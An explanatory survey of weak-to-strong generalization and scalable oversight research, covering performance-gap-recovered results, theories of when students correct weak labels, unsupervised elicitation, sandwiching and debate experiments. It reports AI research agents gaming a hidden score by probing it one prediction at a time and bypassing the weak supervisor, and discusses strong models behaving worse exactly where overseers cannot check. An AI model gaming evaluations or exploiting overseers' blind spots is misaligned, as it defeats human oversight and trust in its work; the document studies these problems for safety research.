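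The labels drew out everything the student knew about A but only a quarter of the possible gain on B. If the student had instead scored 80 on A and 70 on B, the PGR would be 0.5 for each concept and still 0.5 overall. In the first case, an overseer could rely on the student for A, up to the limits of the model's knowledge, but should hardly rely on it for B. She can't tell from the overall PGR which case she is in.

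The headline results for language tasks are medians over the 22 datasets, so a median recovery near 80 percent means about half the datasets were lower. Burns and colleagues plot each dataset separately but, for confidentiality, replaced the names with numbers in random order. Readers can see that recovery varied a great deal but not which concepts had low recovery.

### What a high PGR proves

A high PGR shows that the supervisor passed the test of pointing. In the table, the supervisor applies concept A correctly only 70 percent of the time, yet its labels get the student to apply A as well as the student can. The supervisor doesn't have to describe the concept or check any of the student's answers.

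The overseer also can't calculate the PGR, because that requires the correct answers. She can see only where the student disagrees with her. Suppose she labels 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 70 right, and the student disagrees with her on 20 of the 100. The student scores 90 if those 20 are all among her 30 mistakes, but only 50 if they are all among the cases she got right, which would mean it had learned something else. She sees 20 disagreements either way, so she can't tell from the number of disagreements which has happened.

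The overseer must also have some understanding of what her labels refer to. The label "best move" names a goal that a weak chess player shares with a strong program, even if she often picks the wrong move. The program may reach that goal with machine-only concepts, and she would then get better moves without learning them. Weak labels may let an overseer benefit from a concept she lacks, but she can't label examples of that concept.

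### Two differences from supervising a superhuman model

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem. The first is that future models may imitate their overseers' errors more readily. Models train on a vast amount of human writing, so they get good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, and a superhuman model could easily become the human simulator of the vault example. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting small language models. In the experiment, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did.

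The researchers tested the effect of easy imitation by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, so the student could match the supervisor's labels by repeating them. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme test, because a real model would have to predict the overseer's answer instead of reading it, but it shows that the good results depended on imitation being difficult.

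The other difference is that a model's training text contains human-level answers. GPT-4's training text very likely included simple science questions much like those in one of the tasks, so the weak labels may only have drawn out answers that people had written down. Nobody will have written down a future model's superhuman knowledge, so it may be harder to draw out.

The researchers tested this partly with images. The supervisor was the image-recognition network AlexNet, and the students were two networks that had learned from pictures without category labels. AlexNet identified 56.6 percent of the test images correctly. One student reached 60.7 percent against a ceiling of 63.7, a PGR of 0.58. A stronger student reached 64.2 percent against a ceiling of 74.9, a PGR of 0.42. Weak labels can therefore draw out a student's knowledge of a category it has never seen named. But people chose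 these categories and can recognise them in a picture, so the test provides little evidence about machine-only concepts.

### Correct labels for easy cases

An overseer who labels hard cases badly could instead label only the cases she finds easy and hope that the student extends the concept to the hard ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. Burns and colleagues tried it with chess puzzles, which have Elo ratings based on how hard people find them. They trained students on puzzles rated below a cut-off, which they varied from 800 to 1300. The students improved on the test puzzles overall, and often on those rated around 1500. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did about as well as the same model without the training, or slightly worse.

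Later results differ on how well models trained on easy problems handle hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data. Its own analysis, which rates difficulty by how models perform, finds only limited generalization from easy to hard or from hard to easy. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports training Qwen models on problems about small graphs (networks of points and links). Basic supervised training, the method closest to learning from labels, did not improve the models' answers on larger graphs. The other training methods did, and a form of reinforcement learning worked best, but accuracy still fell as the graphs grew.

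Part of the disagreement may arise because cases are hard for different reasons. A larger graph can require more steps of the same procedure, while a harder chess puzzle may require an idea that never comes up in easy ones. Easy cases can point to a concept only if they involve it.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods under more realistic conditions, using datasets in which truth was not the most salient feature, nearly all the training examples belonged to one class, or some questions had no correct answer. One method learned a direction for truth from easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge harder claims. Others used no labels. No method did well reliably. The researchers didn't test weak-to-strong training, but they note that it uses confidence terms similar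 to those in some of the methods they tested.

### Newer models and harder tasks

Many of the newer experiments use small open models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) covers text classification where the test texts differ in kind from the training texts. The figures are the percentages of texts classified correctly, with the PGR in brackets.

| | Llama, 1 billion parameters supervising 8 billion | Qwen, 0.5 billion supervising 7 billion |
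|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 68.2 | 66.3 |
| Plain training | 68.6 (0.11) | 67.7 (0.30) |
| Confidence loss | 68.2 (0.005) | 67.1 (0.18) |
| The paper's new method | 71.1 (0.75) | 70.2 (0.86) |
| Ceiling | 72.2 | 70.8 |

Here the confidence loss did worse than plain training. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2023 result, because the loss also did slightly worse there when the student was small. The new method, which combines labels from three weak models, recovered most of the gap, with a PGR of 0.75. But the gap is only about 4 points, so this amounts to about three more correct answers in every hundred.

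A wide gap between supervisor and student is still a problem in some settings. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), models trained to give answers people prefer improved much more when supervisor and student both had 7 billion parameters than when the supervisor had only 1.5 billion. This resembles the chess result and is discouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise a model far more capable than people.

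*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that strong models trained on mathematics problems learn their supervisor's errors. It also found that throwing out the wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, and the strong models then do poorly on hard ones. A two-stage method that improves both the labels and the questions reached a PGR of up to 100 percent on some models.

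Reinforcement learning can also use weak supervision, by rewarding a model's answers with an unreliable score. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds that success depends mostly on what the model learned beforehand. Some models quickly earned high rewards by memorising, and their reasoning didn't support the correct answers they gave. More reinforcement learning was unlikely to help those models, but first training them on written-out reasoning helped. This fits the view that weak supervision mostly draws out abilities a model already has.

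*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes that a weak supervisor write critiques of the strong model's answers instead of providing labels, since the supervisor may notice a flaw in an answer to a problem it could neither solve nor grade. The critique can be incomplete, as long as it doesn't mislead the strong model.

### Human supervisors

Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results by having people, such as third-grade pupils, supervise a strong model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did use labels from people, though mainly to show that a model could do better without them. Their method has the model label the examples itself and looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

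score = α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The search starts with a few randomly labeled examples, typically eight. It then takes another example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the labels so far, and fixes any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labeled correct. It keeps the new label if the score rises, and sometimes if it falls, so that it can recover from early mistakes.

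One task was to read two blog posts and say which was more likely to be written by a man. Five people were right 60 percent of the time on the test examples. The model reached about 80 percent with its own labels, the same as with correct ones. The researchers also showed the model 48 examples that people had labelled with only 54 percent accuracy, and it did worse than when it used only its own labels.

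Wen and colleagues also trained two versions of an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, one with a reward model trained on human labels and one with a reward model trained on the model's own labels. The two did equally well on average, but the version without human labels was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and coding.

Labels still matter when the overseer uses a criterion the model wouldn't predict. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method without labels did no better than chance. That method can find a coherent way to sort the examples, but it has no information about which way the overseer chose.

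A person may also be unable to draw out a model's knowledge because she doesn't know what to ask. *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* describes an exercise from an Ancient Greek textbook that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong by default. The author could get the correct answers from it, but only by knowing what to ask about. Other people tried to do the same without knowing any Greek, and none of them found a method that worked on Opus 4.6. A newer model, Opus 4.7, then solved the exercise at the first attempt, without needing supervision.

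### AI agents that search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Anthropic researchers Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train on weak labels. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

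One of their methods, which scored 0.93, has steps that need little from the supervisor. It presents each pair of answers to the student in both orders, then looks in the student's activations for a direction whose value reverses when the order does, as a real preference should. This uses no labels, but it doesn't show which end of the direction means "better". The method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. A supervisor that is right only slightly more than half the time can make that choice reliably if there are enough examples. If the direction tracks something other than which answer is better, such as length, choosing an end won't correct the error.

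The method then trains the student on the weak labels, giving more weight to examples where the label and the direction agree. Finally, it makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves towards those that make the student's answers more confident and more consistent when the order changes.

These scores probably overstate how well the methods would work for a real overseer. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and received a PGR calculated from the hidden correct labels each time. An overseer of a superhuman model would have no such score. Some agents exploited the score by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak supervisor unnecessary. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the researchers detected and disqualified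 such entries.

Tests on new tasks are better evidence, although the researchers still allowed some tuning. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice that of the best human-tuned method. A second method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it improved the score by half a point, which is within the margin of error. They suspect that asking the model only for a single letter, A or B, was too crude a way to read its preferences.

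For now, Wen and colleagues can follow the agents' methods, and checking one takes them far less time than inventing it would. They expect the methods to become harder to follow if agents keep optimising for the score alone, and suggest training the agents to propose methods that people can understand.

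## Which concepts weak labels reach and which they miss

Two equally accurate supervisors can bring out very different amounts of what a student knows, because they make different mistakes. Some concepts are also easier to bring out than others. Burns and colleagues studied both effects in the GPT-4 family of models. They measured how much students copied the supervisor's mistakes and how salient a concept was to the student, meaning how readily the student picked it up from a prompt or a little training.

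### How much students copy

If a student learns the concept first and the supervisor's mistakes later, its accuracy should peak partway through training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy rise and then fall during the first pass through the training examples. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. An overseer couldn't do this, because finding the best moment takes correct labels. She could stop when the student best matched her own labels, but that lost about 10 of the 15 points.

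Agreement between student and supervisor is a more direct measure. If the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 85, they must share at least 15 mistakes, because at most 70 of the answers they agree on can be correct. With plain training, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some of the supervisor's mistakes.

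The researchers then varied the kind of mistake in a simplified experiment on science questions. They trained linear classifiers on activations from one mid-sized model. Each supervisor used only some of the numbers in an activation, and its student used those and more, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. These students were only slightly more accurate than their supervisors. When the researchers instead started with correct labels and flipped them at random until they were wrong as often as the supervisors' labels, students became much more accurate than the labels. In a third version, the researchers added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been without the flips, so it had removed the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones.

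A student can average out random mistakes because nothing in the question predicts them. On the language tasks, the researchers made the mistakes predictable by flipping the labels of the longest questions. Students learned these mistakes much faster than a real supervisor's, although the labels were no less accurate. Human mistakes may well be closer to the predictable kind. For example, a strong model could easily predict the mistakes of a rater who tends to approve long or confident answers.

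### How salient the concept is

Burns and colleagues compared training with prompting on seven of the language tasks. Given five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many tasks as after full training, while most smaller models did poorly. So five examples were often enough to show a large model which concept was wanted. Scores dropped when the examples had weak labels. Overlap with the pretraining text may also have made these tasks unusually easy to prompt for.

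Another measure of salience is how well a linear classifier can predict a concept from the student's final activations. The researchers trained such classifiers on correct labels, before and after the student had trained on weak labels, and averaged the results over several language tasks.

| What the researchers trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the original model | 72% |
| Linear classifier on the model after training on weak labels | 78% |
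| Whole model on correct labels | 82% |

Training on weak labels closed 60 percent of the gap between the first figure and the last. This made the true concept easier to read from the activations, even though many of the labels were wrong. The classifier was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers. The student apparently represented the concept better than its answers showed, but reading the concept out required correct labels, which an overseer of a superhuman model may not have.

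These measurements describe salience but don't explain it. If a concept counts as salient because a few labels elicit it, calling it salient doesn't help predict which concepts a few labels will elicit. Burns and colleagues list a good definition of salience as an open problem. Theorists have tried to explain more by using simpler models to work out the conditions for a gain.

### Mistakes that clash with correct labels

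Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, propose that a student corrects its supervisor when it can't fit the mistakes without getting other labels wrong. Their theory starts by giving each case a set of neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text or inputs with similar activations. It makes two assumptions:

- Robustness: the student usually gives neighbours the same answer.
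- Expansion: wrongly labelled cases have many correctly labelled neighbours. For any sizeable group that makes up a share *u* of the wrongly labelled cases, its neighbours make up more than *cu* of the correctly labelled ones.

A simplified version of the argument takes a student that always gives neighbours the same answer. Let α be the share of labels that are wrong, and suppose the student copies a share *u* of these mistakes. It then fits αu labels that it would otherwise have missed, but it must also get the correctly labelled neighbours wrong:

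labels gained by copying = αu

labels lost by copying > (1 − α)cu

For example, suppose 20 of 100 labels are wrong and *c* is 0.5. A student that copied all 20 mistakes would also get more than 40 of the 80 correctly labelled examples wrong. A student fits the labels better by ignoring the mistakes, so even training that only rewards agreement with the supervisor leads it to the right answers. Lang and colleagues' theorems are more general and allow a student that treats some neighbours differently.

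Which inputs count as neighbours depends on how the student represents them. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisor is a pair of rules that call a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can memorise the two rules but learns nothing more. A student that starts from a pretrained model's representation of sentences does better than the rules. It can also judge reviews that contain neither word, which the rules leave unlabelled, because those reviews have neighbours with correct labels.

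Expansion fails when mislabeled examples are isolated from correctly labeled ones. If a supervisor mislabels every review that uses a certain kind of irony, and the student represents those reviews as a distinct group, it can copy the mistakes and still treat similar reviews alike. A strong model that distinguishes irony sharply could therefore be harder to correct here than a cruder one. Lang and colleagues found evidence that expansion holds in real data, but they describe their experiments as limited in scope.

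*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows how a student might learn a feature that its supervisor can't use at all. The theory concerns small image networks. Some images contain an easy signal, some a hard one, and some both. In a picture of a dog, for example, the face might be the easy signal and the tail the hard one. The supervisor can learn faces, but it does no better than chance on pictures that show only a tail. When a picture shows both, the supervisor uses the face to give the right label, and the student can use that label to learn about tails.

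Suppose that of 100 pictures, 40 show only a face, 40 show both a face and a tail, and 20 show only a tail. The supervisor guesses on the 20 with only a tail, so it gets about 90 right. A student that learns both signals could get all 100. If no picture showed both, the labels for tails would be random and the student could learn nothing from them. The theorem therefore requires enough pictures with both. With plenty of data, the student made almost no errors while still disagreeing with some of the weak labels. When Oh and colleagues continued training until the student fitted every label, its error rose back to near the supervisor's.

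Weak labels could reach a machine-only concept in one way through its correlation with concepts the overseer knows. An overseer who has never noticed a certain pattern in scans could still teach a model to use it if it often appears with signs of disease that she recognises. If the pattern appears only in patients with none of those signs, her labels don't teach the model to use it.

### Gain as disagreement

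In the second account, the student filters out mistakes that it has no way to represent. Charikar and colleagues proved a version of it in 2024, and Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, restate it for students that fit a linear function by minimising squared error. Such a student can produce certain patterns of answers and no others. The supervisor's error therefore has a part that the student can reproduce and a part that it can't, and the two are perpendicular. If the student is able to represent the correct answers exactly, then

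supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part

gain = filtered part = disagreement between student and supervisor

These are all averages of squares, so the first line is Pythagoras's theorem. If the inherited side has length 3 and the filtered side has length 4, the supervisor's error is 9 + 16 = 25 and the student's is 9. The gain is 16, which is also the average squared difference between their answers.

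This would be very useful, because an overseer can measure disagreement without knowing any correct answers, and could then calculate how much the student had improved on her. But she would have to know that the student can represent the correct answers. In an example from Li and Cai where she doesn't know this, the supervisor's answers are the same in two possible worlds, and so are the student's, but the correct answers differ. The average squared disagreement is 1 in both worlds, yet the student's error is 3 lower than the supervisor's in one and 1 higher in the other. The overseer could not tell which world she was in, however much unlabelled data she had.

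Their main result is that a supervisor's accuracy poorly predicts what the student inherits. In another example, the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers fit if the supervisor's error consists of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 if it filters out the large part, and 2 + 4 = 6, higher than the supervisor's, if it filters out the small part.

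The same problem arises when several supervisors label the data and each must be given a weight. Weighting them by their own errors can be far worse than the best choice. It may nearly exclude a supervisor who makes many mistakes, all of which the student would have filtered out, in favour of one who makes few mistakes but whose mistakes the student inherits in full. Measuring how often supervisors agree with one another doesn't solve the problem either, because it doesn't reveal the mistakes they all share.

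Li and Cai find that a limited number of correct labels is enough to choose between supervisors. The number depends on how many supervisors there are and how hard they are to tell apart, and does not grow with the size of the student's representation. This helps an overseer who can verify some answers, but only with great effort. The theorem doesn't cover the full training of a language model because it assumes that the student's answers depend linearly on the labels.

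### Features from pretraining

Neither of these accounts describes how training changes the student's features. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a small network whose features do change. It learns a reward that is a sum of separate parts, one for each task:

r(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + r₂(θ₂ · x) + … + r_K(θ_K · x)

Each task's concept is a direction θ in the space of inputs *x*. For each task, pretraining has given the student a small subspace (a set of directions) that contains θ, but not θ itself. The weak supervisor has specialised in one task and has almost learned its θ. The student generates inputs that lie mostly in that task's subspace and uses the supervisor's scores for them to adjust its features step by step.

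Awano and Suzuki prove that many of the student's features for the task turn towards θ after a number of examples that depends on the size of the subspace, not the size of the input. If an input has 10,000 numbers and the subspace has 100 dimensions, the student needs on the order of 100^1.5 = 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Without knowledge of the subspace, any method would need on the order of 10,000. In this model, a concept is salient, or easy to bring out, if pretraining has confined it to a small subspace.

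The proof also shows that the student trained on weak labels keeps its features for other tasks under certain conditions, whereas ordinary training on correct labels makes it forget tasks similar to the target. This doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones, because the inputs differ too. In ordinary training, the student doesn't choose inputs from the relevant subspace.

More importantly, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will have a lower error than the supervisor. It explains how a student can quickly learn a concept from a supervisor that nearly has it, but not how the student comes to apply the concept better than the supervisor. It therefore covers concepts the two share, and gives little reason for hope about concepts the supervisor doesn't have.

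### Which account fits the evidence

The three accounts could all be true of different cases, but they make different predictions.

| Account | Main assumptions | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes clash with correct labels | Neighbours get the same answer; wrong labels have many correctly labelled neighbours | Students correct mistakes just as well when the mistakes all fall in one isolated group |
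| Gain equals disagreement | Squared error; the student can represent the correct answers | Two students disagree with the supervisor equally but gain different amounts |
| Training strengthens pretrained features | Pretraining has found the right small subspace; the supervisor nearly has the concept | A student without the relevant pretraining needs no more labels |

The experiments with flipped labels favour the first account. Students corrected random mistakes well, since these are scattered among correct labels, but quickly copied mistakes on the longest questions, which share an obvious feature. The third account fits the finding that weak labels made concepts easier to read from the activations. But Burns and colleagues also got gains when they froze the student's features and trained only a linear classifier on top, so a change in features can't be the whole explanation. Training the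 whole model worked better, possibly because this strengthened the features.

A gain over the supervisor doesn't prove that the student knew more. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a student and supervisor that are the same kind of linear model and train in the same way. The student can still outperform the supervisor if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range. With too few labels, it learns too little about the target, and with too many, it reproduces the supervisor's errors. In between, it may keep more of what the supervisor learned than of the noise in the supervisor's training data. A small positive PGR could therefore come from smoothing out noise rather than from knowledge the supervisor lacked. Recovery of most of a large gap is harder to explain this way.

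Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a 2025 study of language models in which adding more labels eventually drove the gain towards zero, even when the student was much more capable. An overseer who adds more labels to make up for their poor quality may get a worse model.

### When the student keeps the supervisor's limits

Other theorists start from different assumptions and conclude that training on weak labels can't reach the target. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) treat the strong model as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas, and assume the overseer wants one of them. The weak supervisor answers from the right concept, but with errors.

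In one example, the wanted concept was a pirate persona, and the supervisor was the small model Falcon 7B. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon 7B answered in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. After GPT-3.5 was trained on such answers, it talked like a pirate but failed when asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", a request the original model handled easily.

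The researchers prove a lower limit on the student's error. Let B_w be the squared bias of the weak supervisor and B_s that of the untrained strong model, which is biased because it mixes in the unwanted concepts. Let η be how strongly training holds the student to its original behaviour. Leaving out a further term that is never negative,

student's error ≥ (1/(1 + η))² B_w + (η/(1 + η))² B_s

If both biases and η are 1, the error is at least 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Any other η raises this minimum, and more labels don't lower it. The student is averaging two wrong answers, and neither contains the information needed to correct the other.

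This result seems to conflict with Lang and colleagues' because the two theories concern different tasks. If the answer is yes or no, a wrong label conflicts with the correct labels around it, and the student can learn from the majority. Somerstep and colleagues consider outputs that vary continuously, where a supervisor may be slightly wrong everywhere in the same direction. The student then has no correct labels to learn from. A chatbot's written answers are arguably closer to this case than to the yes-or-no case.

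To fix this, they have the strong model rewrite the labels before training on them. They put several weakly labelled examples in a prompt and ask the original strong model to answer a new question in the same way. GPT-3.5 then named Paul Newman in pirate style, taking only the concept of pirate speech from the weak labels and using its own knowledge for the facts.

A later paper, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), proves that, under its assumptions, neither weak training nor this refinement converges on the target, however much data there is. The strong model has to guess from the examples which concept the overseer wants. If it gives the pirate 80 percent probability and its usual persona 20 percent, about a fifth of the new labels will be in the wrong style, and a student trained on them will learn the same mixture.

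They also give an idealised procedure that does converge. It sorts the strong model's own answers into groups by concept, finds the group that best matches the weak supervisor's answers, and trains the model on that group alone. It uses the weak answers only to choose the group, so their errors never enter the training data. They tested this on GPT-4o-mini with a persona task and several weak supervisors. Training on the weak answers made the model less accurate. Refinement kept the accuracy but only partly transferred the persona, while the new procedure kept the accuracy and transferred the persona.

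The task was favourable because a persona is visible in almost every answer and simple clustering can find it. Somerstep and colleagues say the procedure may not be practical for tasks like mathematical reasoning. The procedure also works only if the concept is already one of the groups. The overseer has to recognise which group she wants, and her examples have to be closer to that group than to any other. If a strong model distinguishes two kinds of honesty and the overseer's examples fit both, the procedure can't determine which one she meant.

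### Elicitation without labels

If the strong model supplies most of the knowledge, perhaps it can be trained without the overseer's labels. Wen and colleagues' method searches for labels that predict one another well. It beat human labels on the blog posts but failed on the poems about the sun. In their version for larger datasets, the model labels every example and the procedure divides the examples into groups. For each group, a copy of the model trains on the other groups and relabels the one left out. The procedure then fixes contradictions, trains the model on the new labels, and repeats the whole process.

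*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviour across situations. For a set of labels, this is the probability the model gives to all of them together, usually as a logarithm:

coherence = log P(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

The negative of coherence is the labels' description length, the number of bits needed to record them for someone who has the model. Maximising coherence therefore means looking for the labels that the model can describe in the fewest bits. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available measure of brevity because it has learned from more data than anything else. The paper also notes that the methods it covers, including debate between models, have matched training on correct labels.

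Description length also provides a measure of salience. Suppose, using invented figures, that it takes the model 10 bits to specify its usual standard for a good poem and 25 bits to specify "mentions the sun". Both rules sort the poems consistently, so without labels the model uses the shorter one. Now suppose an overseer supplies labels that follow the sun rule but are wrong 30 percent of the time, and the model accounts for this error rate. On pairs of poems where the rules disagree, each label favours the sun rule by about 0.5 bits on average, so about 31 such pairs offset the 15-bit difference. If the rules disagree on half of all pairs, the overseer needs about 60 labels.

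But the overseer's mistakes may follow a pattern. Suppose a third rule, "whatever this overseer would choose", reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, and takes 1,025 bits to specify. The sun rule needs another 0.88 bits per label to record which labels are wrong, so after about 1,100 labels the rule that copies the overseer becomes the shortest description. She therefore gets the concept she meant if she supplies between about 60 and 1,100 labels. With fewer she gets the model's own standard, and with more she gets a rule that repeats her mistakes.

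This range is narrower for a less salient concept. If these are the only three rules, a concept that takes more than about 230 bits to specify never wins, because by the time there are enough labels to outweigh the model's own standard, copying the overseer is already the shorter description. The overseer could widen the range by making fewer or less predictable mistakes, or by choosing examples on which her concept and the model's usual one disagree.

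Methods that rely on coherence alone have no such range, because they have nothing to outweigh the model's preferred rule. This is consistent with Canavan and colleagues' tests, in which several methods became unreliable when truth was not the most salient feature. Repeated relabelling can make the problem harder to see. If the first labels follow a consistent but unwanted rule, training on them makes that rule easier to predict and raises the coherence score.

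A high coherence score also doesn't indicate whether the overseer understands the concept. A model might sort drug candidates by a property that no chemist has described, and its labels could predict one another almost perfectly. A chemist overseeing the model would know that it was applying a consistent standard, but not whether that standard was safety.

### Where only the strong model knows the answer

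The cases that matter most for oversight are those that the strong model understands and the supervisor doesn't, because a strong model might behave well wherever the supervisor can judge it and badly elsewhere. Yang and colleagues looked for this in *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024). They sorted cases by what each model knows and checked whether the strong model behaved worse where the weak one lacked knowledge. Somerstep and colleagues cite the study as evidence that training by a weak supervisor can lead a strong model to deceive.

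Worse behaviour in those cases doesn't have to involve deception. Suppose a strong model trained on correct labels gets 500 test cases right, and its weak supervisor gets 350 of those right and 150 wrong. When trained on the weak labels instead, the strong model gets 7 of the 350 wrong (2 percent) and 60 of the 150 wrong (40 percent). A model that simply copied some of the supervisor's mistakes would produce this suspicious-looking pattern, because the supervisor's labels tend to be wrong on cases like the 150.

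To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could train the same model on the same labels again, but add a second goal that conflicts with the first, such as being helpful when the labels are about avoiding harm. If mistakes rise from 60 to 90 among the 150 and stay at 7 among the 350, copying can't explain the increase, and the model has given up performance on the first goal only where the supervisor couldn't tell.

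Even that wouldn't show that the model was deliberately exploiting the supervisor's ignorance. Correct labels penalise bad behaviour in the cases the supervisor understands, but wrong or missing labels let the second goal shape behaviour in the others, so ordinary training could produce this result in a model that doesn't represent what its supervisor knows. The overseer has the same problem either way. If she checks only cases she can judge herself, she will find mistakes in about 2 percent of them both before and after the second goal is added.

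## Judging answers that rest on concepts the overseer lacks

To catch those mistakes, the overseer has to judge cases that are currently beyond her. Learning everything the model knows would take too long, even if she could. Scalable oversight tries to give her just enough help to check the model's answers.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching to test how well such help works. The experimenter picks a task that the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people work with the model until they are confident in their answers. The experts can't help them and only mark the answers at the end.

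Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simple version with answer keys in place of live experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter language model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others concerned 5,000-word stories, which participants could not read in full within the five-minute limit.

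| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

With the model's help, people closed a little over half of the gap with the experts on the exams and nearly two thirds of it on the stories. They learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked it to define terms before asking for an answer. They also asked about each option in a new conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it. Most of these methods work for someone who knows nothing about the subject.

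Some features of the experiment made it easier than real oversight. The researchers told participants the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which methods worked. The results also exclude two of the ten participants, who had done better alone than the model did. Even so, when the group's combined confidence in an exam answer was 99 percent, the highest the scale allowed, the answer was right only 81 percent of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims because they knew too little to check them.

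### Two models argue before a judge

Someone chatting with a single model has to find its mistakes herself. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second model has a reason to point them out. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates as follows:

1. The experimenters take a question with two possible answers and assign one answer to each of two debaters.
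2. Both debaters write a short argument without seeing the other's.
3. They read each other's arguments and write again, for three rounds in all.
4. A judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

A debater wins if the judge picks its answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Debate relies on correct answers being easier to defend than incorrect ones, since a false claim gives the opponent something to attack.

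The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, the researchers tried consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge questions it.

| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
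| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Human judges of debates were about as accurate as people who can read the story, who score roughly 89 percent on such questions. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. The drop in consultancy accuracy matters for everyday use of AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The paper cites research in which human judges in consultancies made many of their mistakes because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

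### Missing facts and missing concepts

The judges in these debates lacked a text, which is easier to make up for than a missing concept. If the question is why a captain turned back, and one debater quotes a sentence saying that the ship had run out of fuel, any reader can answer it. But a weak Go player can see the whole board and still not know whether move 37 is good.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges on nine sets of questions. In three sets, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, science and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and its only disadvantage was usually that it was a weaker model.

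Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. Without a hidden article, the advantage over answering alone was small or absent. On the text-only questions without a hidden article, GPT-3.5 gained from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant gain, and Gemma 7B did better without debate.

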